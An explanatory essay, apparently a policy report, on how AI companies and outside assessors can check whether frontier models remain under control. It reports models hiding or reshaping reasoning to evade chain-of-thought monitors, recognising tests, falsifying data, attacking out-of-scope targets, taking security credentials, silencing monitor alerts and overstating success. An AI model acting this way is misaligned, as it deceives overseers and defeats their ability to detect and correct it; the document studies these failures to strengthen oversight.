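Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. Transformer reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a human expert about half an hour. That is about ten times as long as an expert needs for the problems Sol could solve this way.

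OpenAI also tested whether models could control the form of their reasoning when told to, for example by writing it entirely in lowercase. With reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. This is a concern because a model that can do this could also keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

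These measurements of what Astra can do don't show that it wants to hide anything. OpenAI points out that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitors. It also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require a lot of written thought may still be visible. But it says that if later models showed similar declines, it would probably soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

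Nobody has publicly explained the decline. Fortune (2026) reported that safety researchers worry that a new design in Astra lets the model do some reasoning without putting it into words. Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that the first press report of this had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited how far it used the design. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but is still investigating the cause.

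OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its alignment tests suggested that the model was less likely than Sol to break rules. In one test, staff simulated how each model would have continued 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73.

However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour in this test by judging the models' reasoning. If its monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious violations but only 37% of Astra's, each model would have committed about 91, and Astra would look better only because it was harder to monitor. No published result shows a gap that large, and Astra also did better in tests that judged its actions, so some of the improvement is probably real. But OpenAI used the alignment results to justify accepting weaker monitoring, which could itself have made those results look better.

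### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently in a test than in real use if it knows it is being tested. This knowledge is called evaluation awareness. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

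The table shows how often models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The results come from OpenAI's Astra system card, which includes work by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception.

| Setting | Model | Runs that mention a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original coding tasks | Several models | 0.76% |
| OpenAI's simulation of those tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
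| OpenAI's simulation of those tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

These figures are probably too low, because they count only suspicions that the model wrote down, and Astra writes down less than earlier models. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that a low rate of misbehaviour was weak evidence that Astra was aligned, because the model was so aware of being tested.

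When OpenAI excluded every simulated task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it recognised the test, but it can't account for cases where a model suspected a test without saying so.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available by accident. The model attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, so it may have attacked partly because it thought no one could be hurt. The institute couldn't yet tell how much this suspicion affected its behavior. Even if the effect was large, it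 would offer little reassurance, because the institute noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before acting outside their limits.

The same results show that finding no failures in one test proves little. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran its own test, giving models very hard hacking tasks and planting a tempting target outside the permitted area. Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that the absence of failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The institute's simulation, which used a different temptation, had already produced failures.

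### Models that check other models

Developers increasingly use models to watch and grade other models because people can't read tens of millions of runs. OpenAI's monitoring begins with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. In August, OpenAI said it expected models "to soon drive most security work", including defending against other models.

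OpenAI also uses models to help grade its progress. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the simulated coding tasks in the Astra tests looked realistic, and it acted as the monitor in the main monitorability tests. It may have been the best tool available, but models from one company often share training data and methods, so they may share blind spots, and using three of them doesn't provide three independent opinions.

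During a long task, a model writes a summary of its progress for the next stage to use, but these summaries can be unreliable. Mediafax reported that OpenAI found instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the monitored summaries in Sol's training, and in 0.27% for Astra. Someone who reads only the summary could miss a problem that is obvious in the complete record.

Models can write code for monitors and tests. If staff rely on another model to review changes to that code, they might not notice a weakened safeguard.

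### How a company stops noticing

People in a company can miss a loss of control even when evidence of it exists. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described several ways this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 shuttle disaster.

She called one of them structural secrecy. In a large organisation, specialists know different things, and each layer of management receives a shorter version of what the layer below knows. As a result, it can happen that no one has all the information, even when nobody is hiding anything. This fits OpenAI's failure to connect what one team saw in May with what another saw in June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

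AI companies' deliberate secrecy adds to the problem. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking information about the design of its models. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had led the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported that the three had raised concerns inside the company about new designs that could make models harder to understand. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns". The researchers dispute this.

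A company has good reason to protect its designs, since a rival or a hostile government could copy them. But whether a monitor will work may depend on the design, so the people who know the design have to be able to discuss it with those who build the monitor. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may also make other staff more cautious about whom they talk to.

Bad news also tends to get milder as it moves up an organisation. In January 2003, for example, a piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers studied the possible damage using a model based on much smaller pieces, and briefed managers with slides. The title of one slide suggested that the analysis was conservative. Small type far down the slide showed that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the test data. The Columbia Accident Investigation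 Board wrote in its report later that year that a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at risk.

By this standard, OpenAI's summary of the Astra launch was fairly good, because it listed the fall in monitorability as one of its seven main points. David Robinson, who led the writing of such reports at OpenAI, nevertheless resigned in the autumn and said that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough". In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he blamed culture more than missing rules.

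Sometimes a warning reaches the top intact and executives still don't act on it. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times article, described emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face, warning that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. The reporters saw messages, so this is stronger than hearsay, but the employees were anonymous and their account of what followed is one side of the story.

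Vaughan's best-known idea is the normalisation of deviance. An organisation sees a result that its own rules don't allow. Staff examine it, find a reason to tolerate it and carry on. Nothing terrible happens, so they come to expect that result, and the next, slightly worse one needs less explanation. Vaughan's evidence showed that people at NASA mostly followed the rules as they understood them. Each decision seemed sensible given the one before it, so they didn't notice how far their standards had moved.

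The Columbia report described the same process 17 years after Challenger. NASA's original requirements did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on most of the flights for which photographs existed. Because those shuttles had returned safely, managers gradually came to treat foam damage as a maintenance problem. During Columbia's last flight, engineers tried several times to get images of the wing, but managers did not pursue them. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003, and its seven crew members died. The board concluded that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam did. NASA had investigated Challenger thoroughly and changed its procedures, so knowing about the problem was not enough to keep it from recurring.

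An AI developer has many chances to develop the same habit. In OpenAI's simulation, 13.62% of Astra's tasks were flagged for minor misbehaviour, such as overstating success. That was better than Sol's 19.46%, but an engineer who sees flags on about one task in seven will probably stop being surprised by them. Agents that get around a restriction to finish their work can come to seem merely overeager. Perhaps the June alert already seemed fairly ordinary to the on-call staff who let testing continue.

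The theory is too easy to apply after a disaster. Engineers accept small anomalies all the time, and most of those decisions turn out fine. A fairer check is when the company set its limit. If staff wrote down beforehand that they would tolerate up to five sandbox escapes a month, and four occurred, they are following a policy, even if it's a bad one. A board should worry if they raised the limit from two to five after the third escape.

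### When insiders overestimate the problem

Insiders can also conclude that their company has lost control when fuller records would show that it hasn't. Someone who investigates incidents spends all day looking at failures. In the Astra simulation, that person would have read the 34 serious flags and none of the more than 54,000 tasks without one.

Some alarming cases aren't real, either. Many of the about 1,000 moderate alerts in OpenAI's five months of monitoring came from staff who were deliberately testing the system, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. By the time OpenAI released Astra, only false alarms and staged tests had triggered the highest severity level, which is for actions that look like part of a wider misaligned plan. An employee who heard about one of these alerts but not the follow-up could reasonably have been frightened.

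Better monitoring also makes a company look worse. Suppose its agents commit 100 serious violations a month and it detects 42% of them. It then extends monitoring to 95% of activity and catches 80% of the violations there, so it detects 76% overall. Known incidents rise from 42 to 76 a month, although the agents haven't changed. Even if the true number fell by a third, to 67, the company would find about 51 and seem to be getting worse.

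This probably explains part of the rush of disclosures in autumn 2026. OpenAI had greatly expanded its monitoring in August, and at least two of the incidents it announced in September dated from May and July. The company said these reports describe individual cases and don't measure how often such behaviour occurs. That is right, but it also means nobody can use them to show that the behaviour is rare.

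A developer can correct for the effect by dividing the number of incidents it finds by its estimated detection rate. In the example, 42 divided by 0.42 and 76 divided by 0.76 both give 100, so the board would see that the actual number of incidents had not changed. But a reliable estimate of the detection rate is hard to get.

### Three checks from inside

Planted violations give the most direct estimate of a detection rate. If the monitors catch 140 out of 200, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 76%. Staff should plant some violations where monitoring is supposed to be running but may not be, because otherwise they learn nothing about coverage.

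OpenAI ran a similar test with Astra. It rebuilt parts of its own systems in isolation, then told the model to do a real coding task while secretly carrying out some sabotage. A monitor designed for the test, with access to the model's reasoning and actions, caught almost all of the successful sabotage. The monitoring system the company uses in practice sometimes failed to give the sabotage top priority, and in those cases it wouldn't have paged the security team. A test should therefore count a violation as caught only if someone who can stop the agent hears about it in time.

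Staff can also replay old failures. OpenAI did this before restoring access to the long-running model it had paused in July, and the new monitoring detected many more of the unwanted actions, according to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*. The remaining failures were of low severity.

Both methods test for violations that somebody has already thought of or seen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that the July failures were new to the company and that its existing tests before deployment had not captured them. A model acting on its own goals may also behave differently from one that staff have told to misbehave. A 95% catch rate on planted violations therefore depends on which violations people chose to plant and how they planted them.

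Random audits can find problems that nobody predicted. Staff randomly pick runs that raised no alert and examine them closely, without relying on the monitor. This works well for common problems but badly for rare ones. If auditors check 3,000 random runs and find nothing, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 unflagged runs contain a violation. For a company with 10 million runs a month, that still allows up to about 10,000 violations a month. To bring that limit down to 10, auditors would have to check about 3 million runs and find nothing.

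Auditors can do better by sampling more heavily from runs where a violation would cause the most harm, such as those with access to model weights or security systems. But if they recognise only half of the violations they review, the possible 10,000 violations become 20,000. They also can't sample runs that the company doesn't know about, such as unmonitored work that an agent launched without telling anyone, unless that work appears in the company's records of computing use.

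The remaining check is to keep logs that models cannot alter. A separate team should run the log storage from accounts that no agent can reach, and others should be able to add records but not change or delete them. The logs should include records from the network and hardware as well as the agents' own software, so that a false entry from one source conflicts with an entry from another. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for part of its security monitoring in July, so ordinary access controls may not be enough.

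A log that nobody has altered can still be incomplete, and it may not show why a model did something. It also doesn't help if no one reads it. In one of the October cases, the monitor kept recording its findings after the agent had made sure that no person would receive them. At this scale, staff will mostly use models to search the logs, so they should also read a random sample themselves and compare their conclusions with the models'.

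## What outsiders can check

One weakness of planted violations, random audits and protected logs is that the company runs them itself. Its staff choose the tests, and its executives decide whether anyone else sees a bad result.

An outsider has less to lose if a release is delayed, so they have less reason to read an ambiguous result generously. An assessor who evaluates several developers can also compare them. A monitor that catches 75% of planted violations looks less impressive if a rival's monitor catches 95% of the same set. Regulators and courts can compel a company to hand over records it would rather keep private.

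Outsiders usually know less than staff about how a company's systems fit together. They see only what the company shows them, and they have to finish quickly. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let it query the model and read its raw reasoning. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. A test like this can show what a model can do, but it provides little evidence of whether the company controls the model.

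Outsiders may also be unable to check a repair. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, and that its own testing confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute could not run the tests it needed to verify the final version.

### Two investigations after July

METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI twice in the summer of 2026, both times with the company's permission.

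In the better-known investigation, into the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first gave the three researchers two days on site and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that there were no good approaches yet for understanding what agents are doing when many work together. Although the researchers were independent of OpenAI, they faced the same technical problem as its staff.

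The other investigation ran from 21 July to 11 August and tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

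METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. It also estimated that, for models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If monitors caught 70% of serious violations in eligible traffic, the invented rate used earlier, and violations were spread evenly across all traffic, they would catch between 53% and 66% of the total. A board needs this kind of estimate, and it is more credible from someone who didn't build the monitor.

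OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, released on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The company says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. They assessed the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so coverage may well be better now, but only OpenAI can say whether it is.

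### The September pledges and what Anthropic did

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that developers bring outside evaluators into their labs. OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the pledge the same day and promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

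Anthropic explained what this would involve when it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture later that month. Evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that they would verify whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. They would therefore check institutional control as well as the models.

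Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control in negotiations over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open, according to one of Reuters' sources.

In mid-October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a reprint of a Reuters report, says Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the withheld information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR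 team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits. The exclusion of architecture could matter a great deal because, if a new design made Anthropic's models harder to monitor, METR might measure the change without being able to find its cause.

So far only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is creating two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier would see more and could publish without approval.

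Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Bank inspectors also work for the state, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

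Even so, Anthropic has largely kept its pledge with one evaluator. In early November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. The findings alarmed people in the field, according to NPR. A company that wanted only reassurance would probably not have welcomed that report.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors include Transluce, a research group that studies how AI models and agents behave, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model.

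| Assessor | What it examines | Extent of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed | One RL run at first; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
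| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks on site; about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Specialists embedded with OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience for the results |

The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. ITPro lists source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. METR can choose its own priorities within the selected run. If the second Transluce assessment goes ahead, it will also examine how test results affect decisions to release a model, which is closer to a check on the company.

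Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. thezvi thought it resembled contract work for OpenAI, although he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. He also mentioned a report that Goodfire had rejected an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

### Four claims about subversion

Apollo's assessment shows how to make a vague worry testable. Nobody can directly test whether "the models are working against us", so Apollo and OpenAI have divided the question into four claims about subversion (covert action against the developer's intentions). The claims below follow the wording that thezvi quotes, and the suggested tests are illustrations.

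- **"Training did not incentivize subversion."** Assessors can look through the records of RL runs for cases in which a model hid something and received a high reward.
- **"Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion."** They can try to provoke it in several versions of a model, while allowing for the chance that the model recognises a test.
- **"Models have not attempted subversion during internal use."** They can search the records of how staff have used the models.
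- **"Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable."** They can plant examples and count how many the monitors catch.

Each claim could be false on its own, and the remedy would depend on which one was. If training had rewarded subversion, OpenAI would need to change the rewards. If subversive reasoning were undetectable, OpenAI would need to limit what the model could do until monitoring improved.

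The claim about internal use also depends on the claim about detection. If a search of the records would find only 40% of attempts, and a model had made two, there would be a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that the search found neither. Apollo should therefore report the estimated detection rate next to any statement that it found no attempts.

The answers will cover only the claims, models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to. Within those limits, Apollo can see relevant code, training data, rewards and reasoning, and can query intermediate versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists three grounds on which OpenAI may withhold information: technical infeasibility, security and intellectual property. OpenAI may not withhold data simply because they are unfavourable.

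### What the assessors may publish

Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will describe its methods and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) pointed out that outsiders may still be unable to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

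The rules for talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest people. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. Suppose an engineer says a monitor was off for three weeks. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and report what it found. If it had no access to them, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it couldn't report what the engineer had said.

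The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken and an assessor shouldn't print rumours. But it works badly for employees who are afraid of the company, because an unapproved employee can't raise a concern without OpenAI learning that they approached the assessor.

Other assessors have different terms. According to thezvi, Transluce will not be able to share results about internal-only models with the public, although outsiders know least about those models. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that someone could exploit, but it also means that the public may hear about a problem only after the company can describe it as solved.

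### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

Many safety researchers think that OpenAI's agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots". None of the four can read the company's internal Slack, where they could see what staff tell one another.

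METR wrote in October that independent researchers would ideally have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment of the RL run would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI in many cases approves individual members of the assessment teams and that each organisation works under different terms. Different terms also make the results harder to compare.

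The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to, given Altman's public promise. Balesni has reason to be angry with the company, but thezvi, who has no such grievance, came to the same view.

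thezvi also noticed that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. This is probably the most serious gap. Apollo could confirm all four of its claims, and a reader still wouldn't know whether a stop order takes effect or whether warnings reach the board.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

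OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise of employee-like access. Anthropic had already given METR something close to that a month earlier. OpenAI's defence is fair as a description of a pilot, because it signed these agreements voluntarily and the questions about training and monitoring are important.

### What the law can compel

All of these evaluators need the company's invitation. A government can examine a company that refuses to invite anyone, but government powers as of December 2026 leave large gaps.

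California's frontier AI law gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of an incident excludes most unauthorized actions. The public will see only anonymized annual summaries of these reports, which the law requires from 2027.

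The same act protects whistleblowers who are employees of frontier developers and whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger linked to catastrophic risk. They can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate.

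Journalists and embedded assessors aren't on that list, so the act wouldn't protect an employee for speaking to Axios or confiding in Apollo. California's general whistleblower law covers more kinds of worker, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and an unsafe model may not be illegal.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report about them. This gives safety staff a way to reach the board that the chief executive can't easily block.

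The European Union has stronger powers to inspect models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and seek access to source code. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

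These powers apply to models on the EU market. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches that market, and most of the agents in the July incident ran on an unreleased research model. The Commission could probably have demanded information about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, but its power over the research model is much less clear.

Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028, so no developer has yet had to pass one. Until then, the nearest American equivalent is the White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September. The signatories agreed to independent assessments, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced the November agreements and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. That is convenient for OpenAI, because a limited assessment may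 satisfy the accord while giving assessors far less than employee-like access.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have another source of authority over OpenAI in particular. They obtained 20 concessions when they allowed it to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good as well as profit. One concession requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions on safety and security, and the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) considers it the most important. A director who voted against a pause in order to protect revenue would seem to breach this requirement.

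An attorney general would need evidence of why the directors voted as they did. A lawsuit such as California's can produce it, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages and executives to testify under oath. This can establish what a company did in July, but the process usually takes months or years, too long to help anyone decide whether to pause a training run this week.

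The table matches these checks to the questions a board would ask about control. It describes what each check could do with adequate access, which most evaluators don't yet have.

| Question about the company | Most useful outside check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does it know what is running, and with what access? | Embedded evaluators who compare its register with records of computing use | Anything missing from both |
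| How soon does it learn of an unauthorized action? | Evaluators who plant violations; outside victims, who sometimes notice first | How often nobody notices |
| How fast can it stop one? | Evaluators who time an unannounced drill | Whether a stop would work against an agent that had weakened the controls |
| Can it reconstruct what happened? | Evaluators with complete logs; courts that can order records and testimony | Events that nobody recorded |
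| Do staff carry out decisions against commercial pressure? | Whistleblowers; testimony under oath | Whether they would do so next time |
| Do failures recur after a fix? | Evaluators who return to test the fix; incident reports, if the law covers the failure | Failures that take a route nobody has tested |
| Would a model behave the same if it were certain nobody was watching? | None | Tests can only approximate this |
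| Would staff obey a board that ordered a pause against the chief executive's wishes? | None in advance | Drills and written promises are weak evidence |
| Has a model done serious harm that left no record and that no one noticed? | None | An estimate of the detection rate can only limit how likely this is |

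## Choosing between continuing, restricting and pausing

A developer usually has to act before anyone can be certain whether a model is safe. Stopping everything is only one of the developer's options. The table lists these options roughly from cheapest to most expensive, although the order can change. For example, ending a training run in its first week may cost less than holding back a finished product.

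| Option | Doubt it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with more monitoring | Staff trust the model but may be missing occasional failures | Computing power and reviewers' time |
| Restrict users or tools | Certain people might misuse the model, or it might do damage with certain kinds of access | Slower work and unhappy customers |
| Withhold release | The model or its safeguards aren't good enough for the public | Lost sales, and perhaps a lead over rivals |
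| Stop internal use | The model might damage the company's own systems or research | Slower research, including on the next model |
| Stop training | Training may be producing bad behaviour, or a stronger model would outgrow the safeguards | Idle computers and a delay to every later model |
| Withdraw a released model | Staff have found a serious fault after release | Customers' products stop working |

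Extra monitoring is a good response to occasional failures. It helps much less if monitors may be unable to follow the model's reasoning at all, because more copies of a monitor would have the same weakness.

Developers can withdraw a model most easily when an older version can replace it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its model that flattered users, then restored the previous version within days, so most customers lost very little. Withdrawal would be far harder if customers had built products on a model with no close substitute.

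### When a pause is worth its cost

A simple rule compares the cost of a pause with the loss it can be expected to prevent:

Pause if p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious fault, q is the chance that the pause finds and fixes it, L is the loss avoided and C is the loss the pause itself causes.

Suppose a pause would cost $60 million and, if a system had a fault that would cause $10 billion in losses, would have a 50% chance of finding and fixing it (these figures are invented). The expected savings would exceed the cost if the chance of such a fault were above 1.2%, which is $60 million divided by half of $10 billion. In the earlier example of a staff poll, the chance of a fault was about 7% under the more cautious calculation. The pause would then prevent an expected loss of $350 million, almost six times its cost.

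| What changes | Break-even chance of a fault |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% |
| The pause has only a 5% chance of finding and fixing the fault | 12% |
| The pause can't find the fault at all | None, so the pause is never worth its cost |
| The company counts only the $1 billion of losses that it would bear itself | 12% |
| The loss is $1 trillion | 0.012% |

A company pays for its own pause, but other people may bear most of the harm if it continues. With a 5% chance of a fault, the pause in the example would be well worth it for society but not for shareholders. Legal liability narrows this gap. In a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants AI companies to stay responsible for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law.

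The case for a pause is stronger when the harm would be irreversible, which the rule only partly captures. A company can end an unnecessary pause, but it can't take back weights that a thief has copied. The rule stops being useful for the very worst outcomes. If human extinction is treated as an infinite loss, the rule would require a pause for every model with any chance of causing it. It then makes more sense to compare the risk of continuing with the risk of pausing, such as the chance that a less careful developer takes the lead.

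A pause is hard to justify under this rule if developers learn nothing from it. In September, Amodei said a slower pace would be worthwhile only if companies used the time to strengthen safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Before stopping, staff should be able to name the tests they will run or the repairs they will make. They don't always have to find the fault, because engineers who use the pause to isolate a model properly can prevent the loss even if nobody learns what was wrong with it.

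A pause can pass the test and still be worse than another option. With a 5% chance of a fault, the pause in the example is worth $190 million after its cost. If restricting the model's tools cost $10 million and prevented 45% of the expected loss, it would be worth $215 million after its cost.

The inputs are also guesses, and a manager who wants to continue can choose low ones. The calculation is probably most useful for finding out where people disagree. In the first example, a manager who accepts the other figures but opposes the pause must believe that the chance of a serious fault is below 1.2%, which is a strong claim about a system that many of the developer's own staff distrust.

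A developer can make a pause less disruptive by preparing for it. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, pass on a suggestion that developers should plan which other projects would use the computers left idle, and avoid promising release dates.

### Arguments against pausing

The most common objection to pausing is that rivals will continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic made a similar argument about careless rivals when it dropped its pledge to pause. The argument is a serious objection to a long halt by one company.

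The objection is weaker against a short stop. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. If every American developer stopped for six weeks while Chinese developers continued, the Americans would lose about 12% to 23% of a lead that size.

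How much harm a company prevents by restricting or pausing its AI also depends on the danger. If rivals sell a model that helps hackers just as much, withholding its own prevents little misuse. But if the company's own agents are breaking into other firms, stopping them ends that damage, whatever its rivals do.

thezvi thought Amodei's objection applied to a pause that China didn't join, and wanted him to say whether he would support one that included everybody. If he would, his argument about rivals supports coordination and isn't really an argument against pausing.

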